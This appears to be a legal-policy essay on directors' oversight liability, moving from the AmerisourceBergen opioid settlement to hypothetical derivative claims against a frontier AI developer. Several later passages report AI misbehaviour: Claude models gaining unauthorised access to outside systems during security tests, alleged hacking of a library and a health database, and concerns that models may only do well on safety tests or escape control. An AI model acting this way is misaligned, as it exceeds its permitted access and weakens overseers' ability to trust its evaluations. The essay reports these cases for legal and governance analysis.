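The dates below, except the date of final approval, come from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Stockholder Derivative Action* (2025), which the parties' lawyers drafted for the company's shareholders. The final approval date comes from *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund and Teamsters Local 443*, by BLB&G, one of the shareholders' law firms.

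| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 May 2019 | Two funds ask to inspect the company's internal records |
| 7 June 2019 | The company refuses the whole request |
| 13 January 2020 | The Court of Chancery orders the company to produce records |
| 10 December 2020 | The Delaware Supreme Court upholds the order |
| 29 January 2021 | The company hands over more than 26,000 pages |
| 30 December 2021 | The funds file their derivative claim |
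| 22 December 2022 | The Court of Chancery dismisses it |
| 18 December 2023 | The Delaware Supreme Court revives it |
| 24 June 2025 | Both sides accept a mediator's figure of $111.25 million |
| 15 August 2025 | They sign the settlement |
| 13 November 2025 | The Court of Chancery holds a hearing, after which it approves the settlement |

The fight over records took 20 months. Another 11 months passed before the funds filed their claim. During that time the company announced its $6.4 billion settlement with states and local governments, which gave the funds a definite loss to sue over.

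The court approved the directors' settlement more than ten years after the board adopted the monitoring programme at the centre of the case. On the same timeline, a lawsuit over a decision made today would end in about 2037, when many of the directors would have retired.

### Where the money went

BLB&G's *Settlement Stipulation* (2025), the signed agreement, requires the insurers to pay the whole settlement and rules out any personal payment by the directors. The directors denied all wrongdoing. In return for the money, the company and its shareholders gave up every related claim they could have brought on the company's behalf.

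The agreement did not require the board to change how it supervised opioid sales. In their 2021 settlement with the company, the governments had already obtained a promise of such changes, so the funds may have had little left to ask for.

The money from the directors' settlement went to the company that had shipped the opioids, and none of it went to people who had become addicted or to the families of those who had died.

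The $111.25 million was a small sum for a company of that size. It was about 1.7% of the $6.4 billion opioid settlement, and about 1.6% of the $7 billion or more that the funds said the directors had cost the company. The funds' lawyers could ask for up to a quarter of it in fees and expenses. If the court awarded the full quarter, the company kept about $83 million before interest and tax, or 1.3% of the opioid settlement. The trade publication Healthcare Dive called the deal a slap on the wrist compared with the billions the company is paying governments.

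These percentages are a poor guide to how badly the directors behaved. The ten individual defendants could never have paid $7 billion, and they might have won at trial. A 1.6% chance of recovering the full $7 billion is worth about as much as the settlement.

### Settlements at other companies

Directors of other large companies have settled oversight claims for similar amounts.

| Company | What the directors allegedly failed to supervise | Settlement | Who paid |
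| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing | Safety of the 737 MAX | $237.5 million | Insurers |
| Meta | Privacy of Facebook users | $190 million | Insurers |
| McKesson | Opioid distribution | $175 million | Insurers |
| Cardinal Health | Opioid distribution | $124 million | Insurers |
| Walmart | Opioid distribution and sales | $123 million | Insurers |
| AmerisourceBergen | Opioid distribution | $111.25 million | Insurers |

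Some of these settlements also changed how the companies were run. Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Meta agreed to tighten its privacy monitoring, protect employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The Meta case came closest to holding directors publicly accountable. It followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained Facebook users' data. Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. They also alleged that the directors had improperly agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The shareholders had once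 sought $8 billion, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*.

The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and ended the next day, after one day of testimony. Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel had all been due to testify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*. They may well have settled partly to avoid testifying, a benefit the insurers would also have paid for.

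### Why the insurers pay

Large companies buy insurance that covers their directors and officers against lawsuits. Directors particularly need it for derivative claims, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A Delaware company can usually reimburse a director who loses a lawsuit to an outsider, but if a director owes money to the company itself, the company cannot simply hand the money back.

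Companies can get around this restriction with insurance. Delaware Litigation, a legal blog, describes a Delaware Supreme Court decision that lets companies insure directors "against any liability", even liability the company could not cover itself. The case arose from litigation over the fruit company Dole. The Court of Chancery had found two Dole officers liable for $148 million in an opinion that referred to fraud, but the Delaware Supreme Court still upheld the insurance cover, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Del. Supreme Court Weighing Larger Settlement Rule Requires Coverage in Dole* (2021).

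Directors' insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a court's final ruling that it occurred. This gives both sides a reason to settle. If shareholders prove at trial that the directors acted in bad faith, the insurers may refuse to pay. The directors would then risk losing their savings, and the shareholders could collect only what the directors own. A settlement within the policy's limit avoids both risks, but also means no court decides whether the directors did anything wrong.

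With some exceptions, Delaware now also allows a company to insure its directors through an insurer it owns. If that insurer paid a derivative settlement, the company would in effect be paying itself.

### Committees that take over the lawsuit

A board can regain control of a derivative claim even after a judge has found demand futile. It does this by appointing a special litigation committee of directors with no stake in the dispute, often people who joined after the events, to decide for the company whether to continue, settle or drop the claim. A committee that wants to drop the claim must satisfy the court that its members are independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then ask whether ending the case makes sense for the company.

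Cencora ended another derivative claim this way. One of the two funds in the opioid case and other funds had sued over a subsidiary that sold cancer drugs in syringes from a facility it had not registered with federal regulators. The Court of Chancery let that claim go ahead in 2020. A committee of one director, Dennis Nally, then investigated and asked the court to dismiss it. The court did so in November 2023, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Cencora, Inc.* (2024).

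It is reasonable to distrust a committee chosen by the defendants' own board. The same objection applied to the directors who investigated Exxon, although Delaware at least makes the committee prove its independence. There is also a good argument for the procedure, since judges assume the shareholders' specific allegations are true when first deciding whether a claim can proceed, and a committee that has interviewed the witnesses may find that those allegations are false.

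In the opioid case, a board committee delayed the lawsuit but did not end it. The board created the committee of three directors in February 2024, just after the funds had sent the company and the directors 62 requests for documents and 75 written questions. The Court of Chancery paused the case in March, with the funds' consent, and extended the pause four times. The case never restarted, and the directors never had to explain themselves in open court. The committee gave the funds' lawyers more than 14 million pages and spent a day telling them what it had learned, including from witness interviews.

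After investigating the listeria outbreak, Blue Bell's committee decided that the company should pursue the claims against the directors itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). In 2024 the committee handed the case back to the estate of the shareholder who had started it, and the estate took it to trial.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit deter directors?

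Suppose a director thinks that a decision has a 2% chance of leading to a $200 million settlement. If she had to pay it alone, the decision would cost her $4 million on average, and she would think hard about it. If insurers paid the settlement, the decision would cost her nothing. Doubling the settlement would double her average cost only if she had to pay it herself.

Insurers could restore some of the deterrent by charging reckless companies more or refusing to cover them. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered or make them improve. The company also pays the premiums, so raising them hurts shareholders more than directors.

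Directors very rarely pay with their own money. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in the 25 years from 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

Defenders of these lawsuits reply that directors have more to lose than money. Shareholders can obtain embarrassing board minutes, directors may have to testify, and a judge's description of their conduct can harm their careers. The risk of being sued is also high. Shapira observes that an oversight claim now follows virtually every corporate fiasco.

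Blue Bell provides some of the best evidence for this reply. In February 2026 its case became the first oversight claim to go through a full trial, since Meta's had settled almost at once. The company's vice president of operations testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, four years before the recall, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Directors at other companies can see from such testimony how supervision fails inside a company, and few would want similar testimony given about them.

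But Blue Bell's directors also, unusually, had no insurance for the claim. A federal appeals court had held that the company's commercial liability policies did not cover them, according to Adams and Reese's *Ask Not for Whom the Blue Bell Tolls* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) treats the case as a lesson in the risks of "skimpy insurance" and contrasts it with the many companies whose insurers have paid to settle oversight claims. If that is right, insurance also weakens the reply, because it pays for the settlements that prevent public testimony.

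A company can face demands for its internal records even if no case goes to trial. According to Shapira's *A New Caremark Era*, shareholders bringing oversight claims used to have to prove the directors' state of mind without access to the company's evidence. Requests for internal records changed that. According to Bloomberg Law, Delaware's legislature has since restricted those requests in direct response to the growing number of oversight claims. Shareholders can still ask for board minutes and the papers that directors received, which were central to the opioid complaint, but emails will be harder to get.

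Some evidence suggests that derivative claims affect how companies are run. In *Governance by Litigation*, the economist Ian Appel studied American states that had made such claims harder to bring by requiring every shareholder to ask the board first. Companies there then adopted more rules that protect managers from shareholders, which suggests that the threat of litigation had been restraining managers. We can infer little from this about whether the companies' products became more dangerous, and disasters prevented by lawsuits are hard to count.

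Directors only have to try to supervise a danger, and the claim against McDonald's directors failed because the board had tried to improve the company's workplace culture, according to Bloomberg Law. A board that fears a lawsuit therefore has good reason to set up a safety committee, ask for reports and keep minutes, but much less reason to give up a profitable product after reading them.

The judgment in the Blue Bell case could strengthen or weaken even that incentive. The trial ended in late March 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as likely to win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. The law professor Ann Lipton told Bloomberg Law that the court might set a standard so extreme that it "has no real bite".

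### When the harm is too large to pay for

If a disaster bankrupts a company, the company's claims against its directors normally pass to whoever is collecting money for its creditors. Victims with claims against the company are creditors, so some of the money could reach them, but they would not get much. If an AI model caused $10 trillion in damage and the directors had $500 million of insurance, the insurance would cover 0.005% of the harm.

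Larger damages awards would not deter directors more, because a person cannot lose more than they own. To someone with ¥500 million, the ¥13.3 trillion order against TEPCO's former executives, which an appeal court later overturned, was no more frightening than an order for ¥500 million would have been.

Nobody would sue after a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed the shareholders. A director who considered that possibility before a release would have strong personal reasons to avoid such a disaster, but the prospect of a derivative claim would not add to them.

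Lawsuits over smaller accidents might still make a company safer before a larger accident happened. The smaller accident would have to cost the company enough to support a claim, and the claim would have to proceed faster than the technology developed. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders needed 20 months just to obtain the board's records, and an AI developer could release several new models in that time.

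## Applying the precedents to a frontier AI developer

Suppose the $50 billion company in the earlier example is a frontier developer incorporated in Delaware. Its founder controls most of the votes and sits on a board of seven, with two executives who work for her and four outside directors. The charter protects the directors from having to pay damages for carelessness. Some of its researchers think the company's new model could help someone make a weapon that would kill huge numbers of people. The directors vote unanimously to release the model, expecting it to earn the company $5 billion.

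Eight months later, attackers use the model to make a toxin that kills 200 people. The company survives but pays the victims $2 billion. A pension fund that has owned shares all along brings a derivative claim to make the directors reimburse the company, and the directors ask the Court of Chancery to dismiss it.

The court's decision would depend on what the directors knew and did before the release.

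| Before the release, the board... | Closest precedent | Likely ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) weighed the evidence and broke no law | Shell; in Delaware, SolarWinds | Dismissed |
| (b) knowingly broke a safety law | AmerisourceBergen | Continues, but the fund may recover little |
| (c) never received safety reports | Blue Bell | Probably continues |
| (d) received a disputed 1% estimate of disaster and ordered more study | TEPCO; in Delaware, Capital One | Probably dismissed |

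The fund has not asked the board to sue, so it must show that asking would have been futile because at least four of the seven directors could not judge the claim impartially. The rise in the value of the founder's shares does not disqualify her, because all shareholders receive that benefit. Her power therefore helps the fund only if she faces a substantial likelihood of liability. In that case, the two executives who depend on her for their jobs probably cannot judge the claim impartially either, and the fund needs to disqualify only one outside director.

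### The board weighed the danger and broke no law

In version (a), the directors read the researchers' warning and heard from colleagues who disagreed with it. They paid an outside laboratory to test the model, discussed the results at two meetings and recorded their reasons for going ahead.

The court would almost certainly dismiss the claim. The minutes prove that the directors knew about the danger, but also that they considered it. Trower's ruling on Shell would not bind a Delaware judge, but the SolarWinds decision, which also concerned a company that had broken no law, leads to the same result.

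Such a case can fail even when the company has a terrible safety record. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a derivative claim over the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. The defence that would suit this version best is that the board consistently monitored safety risks. Directors of the gaming platform Roblox, whom shareholders accuse of failing to protect children, are making that argument, according to Law360's *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit*.

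The fund could reply that the SolarWinds court left room for a claim over an "extreme" business risk, and that a risk of mass death qualifies. But it would still have to show bad faith, and a board that commissioned tests and debated them does not appear to have consciously ignored its duty.

Another possible claim is corporate waste, a transaction so bad for the company that no sensible businessperson could approve it. In an October 2026 essay on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, the law professor Robert Rhee lists waste as one of four forms of corporate bad faith, alongside intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law and failure of oversight. If the board put the chance of ruin at 1%, a waste claim would be hopeless, because the company expected to gain $5 billion and lose $0.5 billion. If the board's own figure was 50%, the company's expected loss would be up to $25 billion,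 and the directors would find it much harder to explain how they thought the release served the company.

### What the safety laws require

In version (b), the directors knew that the release would break a safety law. Four such laws matter most to the largest AI developers. The New York details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, and the Illinois details come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

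| Law | In force | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
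| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for new general-purpose models | Evaluate the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |

The main duties in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The toxin attack in the example would probably meet this definition.

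SB 53 does not forbid a release merely because it is dangerous, so a developer can publish its assessment of such a risk and then release the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the state's governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

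The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the danger itself, because developers must reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the Act does not set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so a board that takes some precautions can usually argue that it thought they were enough.

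According to Shapira, courts distinguish deliberate violations of clear rules from the ordinary legal risks that large companies take when regulators might disagree with them. This distinction creates a problem for a Massey claim against an AI developer's directors, because the clear rules for developers are mostly about documents and deadlines, while the rules about danger leave much more room for disagreement. Even the ban in SB 1047 would have left a judge to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

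### Breaking the company's own safety framework

A company's voluntary safety policy does not usually have the force of law. But SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose the company's framework forbids releasing a model that can help make a biological or chemical weapon until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. The company's general counsel tells the directors that the laboratory has not finished testing and that a release now would violate both the framework and SB 53. The directors vote to release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch its own.

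The fund would then have a stronger Massey claim than AmerisourceBergen's shareholders, who had to infer from years of lawsuits and suspiciously low numbers that their directors knew the company was breaking the law. In the fund's case, a lawyer told the directors about the law-breaking. All seven directors voted for the release, so all face liability, and the court would probably let the claim continue.

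The fund can sue even though only California's attorney general can collect the penalty under SB 53, because its claim is that the directors were disloyal to the company. AmerisourceBergen's shareholders similarly based their claim on violations of the Controlled Substances Act, although private plaintiffs cannot sue under that law. SB 53 also states that it does not limit rights and remedies under existing law.

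The board could greatly weaken this claim by changing the framework before the release. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As the law is worded, the directors could apparently drop the testing requirement, release the model the next day and publish their justification a few weeks later. They would attract criticism, and any misleading statement in the meantime could break the law, but the release itself would no longer violate the framework.

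A company can also write a framework that promises very little. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" that he considers weaker than its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework had no binding rules for models used only internally. He also complained that the third version of the scaling policy dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

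Amodei has a reasonable point, since a rigid promise may later require a company to do something pointless or harmful. But flexibility also makes a lawsuit harder. If the binding framework says only that the company will "consider" outside testing, directors who consider it briefly and refuse have probably complied. A stricter promise in a separate policy is not clearly part of the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. Breaking it might still cause legal trouble, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

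### Why a duty to publish is less useful than a ban

Suppose instead that the company followed its framework but knowingly published a false summary of its risk assessment. That would also violate SB 53, and a court would probably let a Massey claim continue. The amount the fund could recover is harder to predict.

The company paid $2 billion to the victims of an attack that used its model. The directors would argue that releasing the model was legal and that an honest summary would not have stopped the attack. If the court agreed, the loss caused by the false summary might be only the $1 million penalty. If a law had banned the release, the fund could much more easily connect the full $2 billion to the directors' decision.

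This is probably the directors' best argument in version (b), but it might fail because an honest summary could have led customers to refuse the model or the government to intervene before anyone died. Shapira notes that courts have not settled how shareholders must prove causation in oversight cases, or how to calculate damages when the company profited from evading regulation. The lie would also be good evidence of bad faith, as Boeing's public statements about its safety oversight were.

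A duty to publish also gives a court less to enforce before harm occurs than a ban would. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it releases a model, so in principle a court could delay the release until the report was ready. But the company could then accurately report a severe danger and release the model the same day, whereas under a ban a judge could order it not to release the model at all.

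Incident reporting has a similar limit. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. If an AI agent hacked a stranger's database without hurting anyone, the hack would not necessarily count. A board could stay silent about it without breaking this part of the law.

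Law firms that advise boards may still find SB 53 alarming. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay about AI systems that improve themselves, argues that the law makes managing their risks a matter of legal compliance for large developers. But it advises shareholders to treat a violation as one fact in a larger case, because a company's failure to file a report does not prove that its directors acted in bad faith. That is good advice for an oversight claim, but too cautious for a case like the one above involving the general counsel's warning, in which the directors themselves chose to break a clear rule.

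### No safety reports reached the board

In version (c), the researchers sent their warning to the company's head of product, who never passed it on. The board had no committee responsible for dangerous models and no regular time to discuss them. Its minutes record the model's expected revenue and nothing about weapons.

This is close to the Blue Bell case, and the fund would probably defeat the motion to dismiss. The fund would argue that a company that sells AI models must monitor whether they can kill people, just as an ice cream maker must monitor food safety. Demand would be futile because all the directors served on a board that made no attempt to do so.

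Stanford Law School's essay is more cautious about calling AI safety a mission-critical risk. It describes the safety of self-improving systems as a plausible candidate, but notes that no court has yet ruled on the question and that Blue Bell involved an immediate danger to health in a heavily regulated industry. The directors would also cite SolarWinds.

The essay gives a good reason to doubt another defence a large company might raise, that one AI model is only a small part of its business. If ten products all depend on the same AI system, a failure in that system affects all ten, so a diversified company could be more vulnerable than a company with one product. This would matter at Alphabet, whose models are part of its search engine, office software and cloud services.

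SB 53 makes it harder for a board to remain ignorant. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. It must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report. If the researchers had used this channel and the company had hidden their report from the board, the company would have broken the law. The fund would then have evidence that the reporting system had failed, but if the directors knew nothing about the violation, it could not accuse them of knowingly breaking the law.

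The same rule could protect the directors. They could argue that the company had a reporting channel, that they received everything sent through it, and that the researchers did not use it. Since Delaware requires only a good-faith attempt to set up a system, this is their most promising defence. It would be weaker if the board had never asked whether the channel worked, or had approved a release without asking what the safety researchers thought. A quarterly report may also arrive too late, because a company can finish and release a model between reports.

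The fund could also sue the head of product. In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility, including a duty to tell the board about red flags. The founder could be liable on the same basis if she was chief executive and had seen the researchers' warning. That would help the fund show demand futility, because the two executives would then be deciding whether the company should sue their boss.

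### The board received a disputed 1% estimate

In version (d), one team of researchers tells the board that releasing the model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. A second team puts the chance at 1 in 100,000. The directors order a six-month study and release the model while the study is still under way.

Disagreement of this kind is normal. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught a model to behave safely or only to do well on the tests. Estimates of the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon have different problems because they depend on both the model's knowledge and what attackers can do with it.

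The court would probably dismiss the claim. The closest precedent is TEPCO, whose executives won on appeal even though their only response to a disputed tsunami forecast was to ask for more research. A fund suing under Delaware law would have a harder case than TEPCO's shareholders because it would also have to show bad faith. The directors could compare the 1% estimate to the "yellow flags" in the Capital One case, and ordering a study is some evidence that they took the estimate seriously.

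The fund can argue, as TEPCO's shareholders could not, that the company created the danger by releasing its model and could have waited for the study first. The Fukushima plant was already supplying electricity, so closing it would have had immediate costs. A board that orders a safety study and then sells the product before the results arrive may seem to have commissioned the study for show. Shapira identifies such "cosmetic compliance" as one of the main things that red-flags claims are meant to prevent.

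But the company might gain so little from waiting that deciding not to wait wouldn't look dishonest. Suppose waiting three months for early results would cost the company $250 million and let it halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. The company's expected loss would fall by 0.5% of $50 billion, which is also $250 million, so it would only break even. The public's expected loss would fall by 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion. Directors who cared only about company value could honestly choose either course, even though the benefit to the public from waiting would be 200 times the cost to the company.

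The fund's case would be stronger if the study had no budget or deadline, if the founder had already announced a release date, or if the second team's estimate came from people whose bonuses depended on the launch. Each fact would make it easier to infer that the directors wanted an excuse. The fund could also argue that the directors had ignored a red flag if early results later supported the 1% figure and they kept selling the model without discussing those results.

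### Is outside criticism a red flag?

The researchers in these examples work for the company, but a developer may also receive warnings from outsiders who examine its safety evidence. A shareholder could try to use those warnings in a red-flags claim.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The reviewers, from the research group METR, agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would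 detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The review would be weak evidence that Anthropic's directors had ignored a danger, because the reviewers agreed that the danger was low. They also did not accuse the company of breaking the law. Under the Capital One case's distinction between red and yellow flags, the review looks more like a yellow flag.

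An outside review is stronger as a warning about the monitoring itself. The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that evidence of a faulty monitoring system can be a secondary red flag, even if the system has not reported any serious problem. If an outside reviewer tells a board that its monitoring may not work, the board cannot take much comfort from a lack of reported problems. A board that received such a review and never asked management about it would be in a worse position than one that had received no review.

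AmerisourceBergen received a comparable warning when FTI Consulting criticised how it investigated suspicious orders, and it allegedly changed nothing. Anthropic has responded differently to at least one critical review. METR (2026) published an original and an updated assessment of a section of the company's February risk report, and expected the public version of the report to change accordingly. A shareholder would struggle to argue that a company consciously ignored criticism if it revised its work in response.

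METR's later findings come closer to what a red-flags claim needs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold set in advance helps a shareholder because the directors cannot easily say that nobody had told them what a warning would look like. METR's finding does not prove that the models had crossed the threshold, however. If a company's framework requires action above a threshold, a board that knows the company has crossed it and refuses to act could face the claim in version (b).

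Developers have an incentive to refuse outside reviews, because inviting critics in and publishing their conclusions gives shareholders evidence they would not otherwise have. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. A director who voted to suppress a damning review would find it hard to deny having read it. Courts could reduce the incentive to refuse reviews by treating an invitation to critics as evidence of good faith, and by asking why a board at a similar company never sought an outside opinion.

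Actual incidents are clearer warnings than criticism of a company's evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing AI developers in California cite further incidents, including attempts to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

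Such an incident helps a shareholder more if it resembles the harm that follows. If a model later caused a disaster by hacking a hospital or a power grid, the earlier break-ins would match the harm closely. They would be much weaker evidence that a model could help someone make the toxin in the example.

The board's response matters too. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for cases of this kind, and they found three. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search shows how an AI monitoring system can give a board false comfort, which is Matera's concern. The wider scan is the kind of response that makes bad faith hard to prove.

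### Derivative claims about AI so far

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have brought a derivative claim over catastrophic AI risk. The existing lawsuits against AI companies' directors concern more ordinary losses.

In November 2026 a shareholder sued Alphabet's board in a federal court in California. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint accuses the directors of ignoring red flags that Google was misleading the public and illegally training its AI models on creative works, images and voice recordings. The shareholder says this has led to a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data.

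The Alphabet claim is about AI but resembles the opioid case. Copyright and privacy laws already restrict what Google may do, the directors have had warnings from lawsuits against the company, and the shareholder can cite a financial loss from those lawsuits. A shareholder suing over a model that might kill people next year could cite neither a clear ban on its release nor, as yet, any loss. If the Alphabet claim succeeds, it will show that judges are willing to apply oversight duties to AI companies, but not that they will do so when the conduct is legal.

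Other disputes have less to do with safety. Two former shareholders of the chip company Groq sued over a roughly $20 billion deal that moved its technology and engineers to Nvidia, alleging that there was no shareholder vote or proper attempt to get the best price, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. Investors have also filed a growing number of securities claims about AI, which usually allege that a company misled people who bought its shares. Any damages in those cases would go to the investors, not to the company or the public.

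### Are AI boards already exposed?

Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank, argued in June 2026 that a decision to build or use AI can trigger directors' duty of oversight before anyone switches the system on. He thinks a board almost certainly needs its own way of monitoring AI that handles something central to the business, such as a bank's checks for money laundering. Directors must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on a language model, but they don't need to understand how it works.

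Stanford Law School's essay goes further. It argues that companies often leave out safeguards such as permanent logs or human approval because monitoring is expensive, and that bad faith is easier to argue because the omission is deliberate. The essay is persuasive that these omissions are deliberate, but its argument for bad faith is much weaker. Companies deliberately save money on all sorts of precautions, and courts normally defer to those choices. To prove bad faith, a shareholder would have to show that the directors knew the missing safeguards left them unable to do their job and accepted that.

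Matera takes the more moderate view that AI changes how directors prove their good faith, but not the legal standard. The proof would come from tests, minutes and regular reviews. Directors are not liable merely because a monitoring system failed to detect a danger. On this reading, versions (b) and (c) remain much stronger claims than (a) and (d), however dangerous the model is.

Others think that oversight claims have already grown too large. Yehonatan Shiman titled a September 2026 essay *How Caremark Has Become Oversized*, and four years earlier the judge in the SolarWinds case remarked that these claims had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain". If every accident leads to a lawsuit, directors may spend their time creating records that will look good in court, and a thick file of safety presentations does not necessarily mean that a company is safe. Lawsuits also raise directors'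 insurance premiums for all companies, including careful ones.

This criticism applies more strongly to claims that follow a disaster and rely on hindsight than to a claim like version (b), where the directors knew they were breaking the law. Courts also reject some shareholder claims, as Boeing's victory in August shows. For catastrophic AI risk, the more obvious defect is that the law may cover too little, since a board can read the warnings, record its reasons and legally release the model.

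Keeping the board informed also depends heavily on the company's lawyers. Stanford Law School's essay advises them to present the safety of self-improving AI to directors as a legal obligation, not a business risk, and to explain what SB 53 requires. It observes that directors have a bad-faith problem only if they were told about the law and ignored it, and that a failure to tell them is a governance problem. Telling directors nothing in order to protect them would still be risky, because the Blue Bell ruling allows bad-faith claims against directors who made no effort to set up board-level safety monitoring.
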